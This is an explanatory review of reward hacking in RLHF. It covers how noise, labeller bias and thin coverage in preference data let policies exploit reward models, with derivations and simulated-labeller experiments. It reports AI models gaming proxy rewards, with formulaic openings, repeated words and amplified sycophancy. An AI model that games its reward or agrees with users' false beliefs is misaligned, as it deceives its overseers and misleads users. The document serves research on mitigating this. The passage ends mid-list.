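# Human preference data as a defence against reward hacking in RLHF: quality, diversity and monitoring

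## How preference data shape what a model learns to exploit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Many of the qualities people want in an answer, such as tact or good prose, have no definition that a program could check, but a person can usually pick the better of two answers. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the language model to earn a high score. Developers have used it widely to turn models that only continue text into chat assistants.

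The reward model's score only approximates what people want, and the language model can learn to produce answers for which the approximation is poor. The score then rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. Because the reward model is trained on preference data, which record the response a labeller preferred, an obvious remedy is to collect better data. How much this helps depends on which fault in the data the language model learns to exploit.

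### From comparisons to a trained model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. The result is the starting policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained). They then draw two responses to each prompt from the starting policy, ask a labeller which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. Finally, the policy responds to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No labeller reads these responses, so the reward model's scores have to stand in for human judgements.

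Language models can also supply preference data, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a cheaper substitute for human labels. The survey also lists two uses of reward models besides training a policy: selecting data for fine-tuning and ranking several candidate answers to a user's question.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

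P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 12 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

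The training objective usually has a second term, a penalty on how far the policy has moved:

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the policy from the starting policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The constant β sets the penalty per nat. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was reasonably accurate.

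### Where preference reward models remain in use

By 2026, preference data no longer supplied most of the reward in many training recipes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a general shift to verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs unit tests on code. Models can be trained for much longer on such rewards. Every prompt used in reinforcement learning for the language model Mellum 2 has a programmatic check, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for having no reward model, whose noise "could dominate the gradient signal".

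Reward models are now used mainly for open-ended tasks. NVIDIA trained one for Nemotron 3 Super on two public collections of human preferences (HelpSteer 3 and parts of lmarena-140k) and on newly gathered human judgements. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports using this reward model alongside automatic checks throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end. For the next version, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one joint stage that routes each sample to either a verifier or a reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division. Its reward model, trained on curated preference pairs, compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and the estimated chance that the response wins becomes the reward.

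Concern about reward hacking can influence the order of training stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with eight stages, puts RLHF last so that the model spends less time optimising a reward it could exploit.

For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with written rubrics and trains the policy itself to act as the judge. DeepSeek claims better results from a small, diverse set of human annotations. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writer thought of, whereas preferences can carry information that nobody managed to put into words. Some experimental evidence supports keeping reward models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately, and found that a verifier soon stopped producing gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the prompts, while a reward model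 continued to produce them. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

### Why rare errors matter under optimisation

Even a reward model that errs on only one response in a hundred can be unreliable if the policy, or anything else, searches hard enough for high scores.

Best-of-N, the simplest form of search, samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If 1% of a model's responses have some flaw, and the reward model always ranks flawed responses above sound ones, best-of-N returns a flawed response with probability 1 − 0.99^N, the probability that at least one of the N samples has the flaw.

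| N | Chance that the chosen response is flawed | KL divergence from ordinary sampling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.55 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Only the amount of selection changes.

The last column uses the standard formula for the divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N−1)/N. Let u be the share of all possible responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for the best of N it has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log N + (N−1) × (average of log u), where the average of log u is −1/N. The derivation assumes that no two samples tie and that no response comes up twice. For real language models the formula is an upper bound, which is close when each individual response is improbable. *Theoretical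 guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) develops estimates for cases where it is loose.

Reinforcement learning can push much further than best-of-256, and the KL penalty protects less against rare flaws than one might expect. A policy that always produced the 1% flaw, but was otherwise unchanged, would have a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the flaw had started at one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats, so a flaw ten thousand times rarer would incur only three times the penalty.

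The choice of β decides the rest. Take the 1% flaw again and let flawed responses score one point above all others, which score alike. With β = 1, the policy that maximises the objective produces the flaw in 2.7% of responses. With β = 0.1 it does so in 99.6%. A large β would therefore suppress the flaw, but it would hold back genuine improvements worth the same one point just as firmly. (Real training runs often stop well short of the maximum, which helps.)

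Baldo and colleagues observed this kind of growth in actual training. They trained a language model to write replies for a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the judgements of clinical psychologists. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, regardless of the prompt. Starting with "Okay" is harmless in any one reply but becomes a fault when most replies do it, and a labeller who compares two replies at a time cannot record that.

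### Noise, bias and missing coverage

Preference data can lead a reward model astray in three ways, which call for different repairs.

Label noise consists of errors without a consistent direction, such as misclicks and hasty choices. Suppose labellers would prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1, and one label in five then flips at random. The recorded preference falls to 64% and the fitted score difference to 0.57. A still scores higher than B, and more labels make that ranking more certain. Noise does the most harm when labels are few, because a handful of wrong ones can reverse the ranking.

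Systematic label bias means errors that favour a particular feature. If labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the longer answer a reward 0.41 points higher. Ten times as many labels from the same people would only make that estimate more precise. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, name an authoritative tone and attractive formatting as features of this sort. Both consistently won approval, and both are easier for a policy to produce than better content. The remedy has to change what labellers reward or correct for the bias afterwards.

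Preference data can have gaps in coverage even if every label is right. The comparisons come from one set of prompts and mostly from the starting policy's responses, but the trained policy writes different ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and influential RLHF paper, warned that its reward model had learned from few comparisons over a narrow range of summaries, and that nobody knew how far a policy could be optimised against it before it became unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats reward hacking as a form of distribution shift, in which training moves the policy towards styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the data, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

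Preference data can easily miss rare flaws. If a flaw occurs in one response in 100,000, a random sample of 50,000 comparisons, with two responses each, will contain it about once, and one label gives the reward model little information about it. A policy in training may write far more responses than the sample contains, and a few lucky high scores are enough for it to start producing the flaw more often.

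In practice the faults occur together, and a developer may see only the symptom. *Rufus-Air* tried the varied prompts of HelpSteer 3 for its RLHF stage and found that the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. It attributes this to the reward model's inability to score those prompts reliably. The underlying cause could be thin coverage of complex instructions or poor labels, and a developer cannot distinguish the two from the training curves alone.

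Labellers can disagree because they want different things, although such disagreement is often mistaken for noise. Suppose that 60 of 100 careful labellers want short answers and 40 want detailed ones, and that each would give the same judgement tomorrow. No label is a mistake, no labeller has been misled by a superficial feature, and the data cover both kinds of answer, so none of the three faults is present. But a single reward score can record only a mild general preference for brevity, just as it would if all 100 leaned slightly that way. A policy trained on this score will serve the 60 and neglect the 40. Collecting more labels does not help, and a developer who deletes the disputed comparisons as errors also deletes the evidence that there were two groups.

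Experts can disagree too. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language-model responses, even though they shared a calibrated rubric. Some of this disagreement may be noise, but only where raters would change their answers if asked again.

### How researchers measure reward hacking

Detecting reward hacking requires both the proxy reward, which is the score being optimised, and an independent measure of quality. Studies differ mainly in where they get that measure.

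Simulated labellers are the cheapest source of preference labels. A large reward model, called the gold reward model, labels the comparisons in place of a human population. Researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, then optimise a policy against the proxy while tracking both models' scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits the design to Gao and colleagues, who used it to show that overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, was a persistent problem. The design lets researchers vary the number of labels or the rate of errors. But the gold model is also a neural network trained on preferences, so it may share blind spots with the proxy, and its labels lack the disagreement found in a human population.

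Human ratings of the policy's outputs come closer to the real target. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* plotted people's preference for these outputs against the degree of optimisation and found that it eventually declined. Collecting such ratings at every stage of training is expensive, and they reflect any bias the raters share with the original labellers. For example, if both groups like flattery, a policy that has learned to flatter will still get high ratings.

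Outside benchmarks are the third source. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's score rose throughout 200 training steps, while results on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Results on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Baldo and colleagues treat this divergence as a sign of reward hacking. The sign is only as reliable as the benchmark, and for open-ended tasks the grader is often another language model with its own biases. New prompts alone don't make a test independent. *Rufus-Air* tracked its reward model's score on prompts from an outside benchmark, but a policy that has learned to exploit that reward model could raise its score there too. The benchmark's own win rates are better evidence because they come from a different judge.

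A more common statistic is the reward model's held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons set aside from training on which it ranks the two responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that test sets consist of pre-existing responses, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. A reward model with high held-out accuracy can therefore still misjudge the policy's responses.

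Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide rare errors. The flaw discussed earlier affects 1% of responses, so about 2% of random pairs contain one flawed and one sound response. A reward model that got all of those pairs wrong and every other pair right would have an accuracy of 98%, yet best-of-256 would still return a flawed answer 92% of the time. Shared bias is a harder problem because it raises measured accuracy. If the same people label the training and held-out data, a reward model that has learned their preference for length will score higher because of it.

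*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' accuracy with the quality of the policies trained with them. The correlation was positive but weak, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of differing quality. A gain in accuracy from cleaning a dataset therefore does not, alone, show whether a policy trained with the new reward model would hack its reward less.

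## What theory says better data can and cannot achieve

In a mathematical model of RLHF, researchers can isolate noise, bias or missing coverage and supply unlimited labels, neither of which is possible with a real dataset.

### How much improvement a dataset can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much a policy can improve, whatever method the developer uses to learn from the labels. The achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

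Their model has a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool admissible as answers. Labellers compare M pairs, which someone has picked without knowing anything about the rewards. The starting policy knows nothing about them either, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy sees all the labels and then picks an admissible response. Its average gain over μ obeys

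gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats K and M separately, and the part about K does not use the labels. A response that lies z standard deviations above the mean is rare under the starting policy, with a probability of roughly e^(−z²/2), and a policy that concentrates on such responses diverges from the starting policy by about z²/2 nats. A policy limited to K nats of divergence can therefore gain up to about √(2K) standard deviations. To make this exact, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality, which gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2 for every positive t. Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimises the right-hand side gives an upper bound of σ√(2K) on the gain.

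The half about M does not depend on the divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of each of those is still μ. Any gain over μ must come from the compared responses, of which at most about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. At best the policy picks the one with the highest reward, and the highest of n Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

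This limit is nearly attainable. Given M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and have labellers compare every pair once, so 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses. When M and K are large, this ranking achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit. If the labels contain random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gain is smaller for a given M but grows at the same rate, because each response takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins still roughly indicates its rank.

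The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root by a factor of 1.4, so 500 times as many labels allow about 40% more improvement. In the same paper's experiments with simulated labellers, the best reward reached followed this curve closely. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600 to the fourth power, or about 130 billion. Extra labels help more when few of the compared responses are relevant to each prompt. With p at 1%, the limit rises by a factor of 1.8 over the same range, because 600 comparisons then supply only about a dozen relevant responses per prompt.

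The formula also indicates how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget K that grows in step with log(pM), so 500 times as many labels justify about 6 more nats. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, while a larger one may cause the policy to start overoptimising.

The theorem predicts a plateau in true reward rather than a decline. In the construction that nearly attains the limit, the proxy reward for each response is its expected true reward given the labels. For any policy, the average score under this proxy equals the expected average true reward, so raising the score never lowers the expected true reward. Within this model, overoptimisation requires a proxy that is overconfident about responses for which there is little evidence.

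Several of the assumptions fail in practice. Real responses resemble one another, so a reward model that learns from some comparisons that labellers prefer clear explanations can apply this to responses nobody compared. The half of the proof about M then fails, and the gain can exceed the limit. The logarithm comes from the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution, so if a few responses were far better than the rest, a wider search would gain more. Iterated RLHF breaks the assumption about the choice of pairs, since labellers in later rounds see the output of a policy that has already improved. Aouad and colleagues leave other reward distributions and adaptive collection to future work. The most important assumption for reward hacking is that labellers judge by the true reward and err only at random.

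### Responses that the labels barely cover

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so a label on one pair is informative about every response with the same features. Fitting the weights to n comparisons gives an error that shrinks as √(d/n), but only in the directions in feature space in which the compared responses differed. If they rarely differed in some feature, its weight stays uncertain even with many comparisons.

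A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward often picks one whose reward is overestimated. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one. A more cautious method calculates the lowest value consistent with the data for each policy, then picks the policy for which this value is highest. On the same problem, its loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This method needs good coverage only of what the best policy does, while plain fitting also needs enough labels on every bad response to rule it out.

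The same mathematics shows which labels to buy next: comparisons between responses whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two ways that thin coverage does damage. In the first, called Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good by chance. Suppose response A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and the starting policy gives each a third of the time. Labellers have compared A with B thousands of times but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the Bradley-Terry fit pushes C's score as high as it can, because every increase makes the one observed label more likely. Suppose regularisation stops C at 2 points above A, with B 1 point below A. With a KL coefficient β of 0.5, the best policy under these scores gives C 98% of the time, and true reward falls from 0.33 to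 0.02. Even thousands more comparisons of A with B would not correct C's score.

In Type II reward hacking, a good response looks bad by chance. Suppose C is now worth 1 and the others 0, and the starting policy already gives C 90% of the time. There is again a 27% chance that C loses its only comparison and ends up 2 points below the others. If that happens, training with the same β cuts C's share from 90% to 14%, making a nearly perfect policy much worse.

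The KL penalty prevents neither failure. The policy diverges from the starting policy by about 1.0 nat in the first example and 1.6 nats in the second, less than best-of-16 sampling produces. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting policy, but in these examples it needs to stay close to the responses labellers have judged. These are roughly the same when the starting policy wrote the compared responses, but they can differ greatly when a developer reuses a dataset of other models' responses, as many do.

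Rashidinejad and Tian prove their results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and for several of its variants. At any dataset size, these methods have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 to Type I reward hacking and more than 0.1 to Type II, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Failure at every size requires the neglected response to become rarer as the dataset grows, since a response with a fixed share of the comparisons would eventually collect enough labels. This condition fits language well, though it would be odd with only three responses, because the possible responses in language outnumber any dataset.

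More labels on C would fix both failures. Caution fixes only the first and can worsen the second, because a cautious method marks C down for having few labels even when C is good. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore combine a cautious objective with a rule that reduces the influence of poorly supported comparisons. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, but this is only indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking.

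*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much coverage is enough. Global coverage means that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the data-generating policy does. For any response, there is a policy that always gives it, so the data-generating policy must give every possible response, including nonsense, a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy.

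DPO needs global coverage, whereas local coverage can be enough for RLHF with a separate reward model. RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses the policy generates during training, which keeps the policy within a bounded distance of the starting policy as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. DPO controls this divergence only on responses in the dataset. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, the data cover two of three responses, and a DPO policy matches the labels on those two almost perfectly while moving some probability to the third. The theorem counts this as an infinite loss, even if the third response is not a bad one, because the objective includes the KL divergence, which is infinite when the starting policy gives that response zero probability.

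Unlabelled data can fix part of this problem. Song and colleagues extended DPO with a KL penalty on the policy's own unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 50.5%.

For RLHF, their guarantee is that the loss is at most proportional to C × √ε, where C is the local coverage constant and ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. The loss can therefore be large even when ε is tiny, if C is large. For example, suppose the true quality of the starting policy's responses follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except one. That response has a probability of one in a million and a true quality of −1, but the reward model scores it at 9. The root mean square error, √ε, is then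 only 0.01. The best policy under this reward model behaves as follows.

| KL coefficient β | Share of the misjudged response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 90% | −0.7 |

True quality rises and then collapses, the usual pattern of overoptimisation, even though the reward model scores 999,999 responses in a million correctly.

The sources disagree about whether the KL penalty can replace confidence bounds. Zhu and colleagues regard it as a practical substitute, justified by their analysis, for neural networks, where the kind of bounds they use cannot be computed directly. Song and colleagues conjecture that the penalty is too weak, because the KL divergence is an average and can stay small despite extreme changes in a few responses. With a KL divergence of about 1 nat, a policy can devote 1% of its output to a response that used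 to be e^100 times rarer. The examples above support Song and colleagues. The penalty helps, but its strength has to suit the worst error in the reward model, which nobody knows in advance.

These theorems also depend on conditions that real training violates. A neural reward model learns its own features, so a developer can't simply list the directions the labels missed. All three analyses assume one fixed reward function underlies every label, so they don't cover groups of labellers who want different things.

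### Why bias survives unlimited labels

With perfect coverage and unlimited labels, the reward model reproduces the labellers' preferences exactly, including any extra reward b they give to a feature such as a confident tone. A response's score is its true quality, plus b if it has the feature.

The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence has a known form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To find the odds of the feature, add up these products over all responses that have it and divide by the sum over those that don't. Every response with the feature contributes an extra factor of exp(b/β). If the feature is unrelated to quality among the starting policy's responses, the factors due to quality average to the same value in both groups and cancel, which leaves

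new odds = old odds × exp(b/β).

The odds of the feature appearing grow by a factor of e^(b/β), which does not depend on the number of labels. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this factor is e², or 7.4. A feature in 10% of responses has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Its odds rise to 0.82, so it then appears in 45% of responses.

A b of 0.2 is a slight bias, with which labellers choosing between two equally good responses pick the one with the feature 55% of the time. The table gives the final share of a feature that began at 10%.

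| How often labellers pick the feature when quality is equal | b | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 46% | 87% | 99.7% |

Extra labels can even make the reward model more likely to learn the bias. After 100 comparisons between responses that differ only in the feature, the standard error of the estimated b is about 0.2, as large as the bias, and the reward model has roughly a one-in-six chance of learning the opposite preference. After 10,000 such comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and the reward model is practically certain to learn the bias.

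The effect on the feature depends only on the ratio b/β, so halving the bias reduces the feature as much as doubling the KL coefficient would. Unlike doubling the coefficient, it doesn't hold back improvements in quality. In this derivation quality improves as much as it would without the bias, which makes the problem easy to overlook. The downsides are whatever harm the feature does and the divergence it uses up (0.4 nats in the example), which a policy with a fixed limit on divergence could have used to improve quality.

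Real features are seldom unrelated to quality. Longer answers are often better up to a point, while agreement with a mistaken user makes an answer worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop this assumption. They study sycophancy in the sense of endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed, and they compare responses that agree with responses that correct the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(score/β) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, which reduces to exp(b/β) in the simple case. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient and state the result as a covariance between agreement and the exponential of the reward.)

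Under weak optimisation, whether agreement grows depends only on the average scores of agreeing responses and corrections. Under strong optimisation, exponential weighting gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. A reward model that looks safe based on average scores may therefore fail later in training.

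Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the labels. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive on average across such pairs. This differs from a majority vote because near-unanimous judgements count for far more than mild ones. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten, and only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward.

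The same authors tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Raising N in best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The language models that wrote the responses were instructed to agree or to correct, so the gap could be different for spontaneous answers.

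Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that human labellers favour agreement. They conjecture that this is partly because a labeller who also wrote the prompt shares any misconception in it. Using independent labellers should weaken this link. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the idea, but it would change who does the labelling rather than how many labels there are, which is the kind of change the derivation implies is needed.

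They also derive a correction for developers who cannot remove the bias at its source. It subtracts β × log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing response when the user's belief is false and this quantity is positive. In the simple case, the quantity equals b. The correction keeps agreement at its starting level while changing the result of RLHF as little as possible. However, it needs a program that detects agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the program's errors. They have not tried the correction in training.

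These results assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs rarely do. Limited data and model capacity can add errors on top of the bias.

### Why no realistic dataset rules out reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set the strictest standard for a proxy reward in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They prove that, when policies can choose among responses at random with any probabilities, a proxy meets this standard only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or values them all equally.

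A proxy reward can rank every response correctly and still allow reward hacking. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 4 and 10, and proxy rewards of 0, 9 and 10. The proxy's pairwise accuracy is 100%. A policy that gives A or C with equal probability earns an average of 5 on both scales. If training moves it to always giving B, the proxy reward rises to 9 but the true reward falls to 4, because the proxy puts B too close to C. Labellers who never made a mistake would not reveal this error, because their choices would show only the order of the responses. In the Bradley-Terry model, how often labels disagree shows how far apart two responses are.

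The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, but it does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, a proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that counts only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others. This exception does not apply to language models, because training can adjust their probabilities continuously.

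The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. The definition also can't help a developer choose between datasets, because any finite dataset leaves some error in the reward model, so careful and careless datasets both fail the test.

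*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a later definition that is easier to use. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's responses. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than it started with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, but optimising a very accurate reward model can still count as reward hacking under it. The reward model that misjudged one response in a million has a correlation above 0.999 with true quality. With β at 1, the policy trained on it improves by one standard deviation, but with β at 0.5 it ends up worse than it began.

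## Experiments with simulated labellers: how many labels, and how accurate

The limits derived above concern true reward, which nobody can observe directly when the labellers are people. Experiments can test these limits with a gold reward model, whose scores are treated as the true reward.

### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the design that later experiments followed. Its simulated labeller, called the gold model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of them for training proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimisation proceeded.

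Gao and colleagues describe the gap between labels and what people want as a second source of overoptimisation. Their design cannot capture this gap, which they call the main limitation of their work. Their dataset also contains no disagreement between labellers, because the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as the preferred one. Experiments of this kind can therefore measure the effect of too few labels or of random errors, but not of a bias that all the labellers share.

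In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) partly tested whether the results depend on using the gold model as judge. They trained a proxy on UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, and had GPT-4o compare the policy at different stages with its starting version. The policy won 50.8% of the time after 79 steps of reinforcement learning and 46.8% after 158, although the proxy reward rose throughout. The direction agrees with Gao and colleagues' results, but the change is small and the judge is still a language model.

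### How true quality rises and falls

One of Gao and colleagues' test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses and a description of a tornado highest among 100. The tornado's proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model also scored it higher than the sponge. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

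Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold score, measured from the starting policy, is close to

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast errors in the proxy erode it. This β is not the KL coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, or 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold near zero divergence.

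The formulas imply that the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = α/2β and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence in nats. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A nat therefore represents a different amount of optimisation in each method, and a safe limit found with best-of-N does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise more.

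Random error in the proxy cannot produce such a fall if it has a simple form. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The fraction is never negative, so under this model more optimisation always helps a little. Since the measured curves do turn down, some errors must be of another kind, and Gao and colleagues expect that most of them arise on responses unlike the training data.

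Their experiments also bear on the dispute over the KL penalty. Varying the penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

### How much extra labels help

With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The effect was less regular than that of proxy size, and Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of labels.

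They did find a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and after 2,000 comparisons the average loss was still 0.686. More training steps did not make up for the lack of data. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially.

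In 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula when they tested their bound, under which the achievable gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to pick the best of N, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N.

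This peak followed the predicted curve closely. R-squared, the share of variation that a curve accounts for, was between 0.97 and 0.99 for the three proxies. For the smallest proxy, it was only 0.80 for growth in proportion to √M and 0.57 for growth in proportion to M. Log M fitted almost as well as the predicted square root of log M, at 0.990 against 0.992. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. Each fit used ten values of M, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

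Three features of the experiment limit what a developer can take from it:

- More labels also meant more prompts and more training. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, and the proxy made one update per 600. The smallest dataset therefore gave it two prompts and a single update, and the largest 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. The curve does not show what 500 times as many labels on the same prompts would do.
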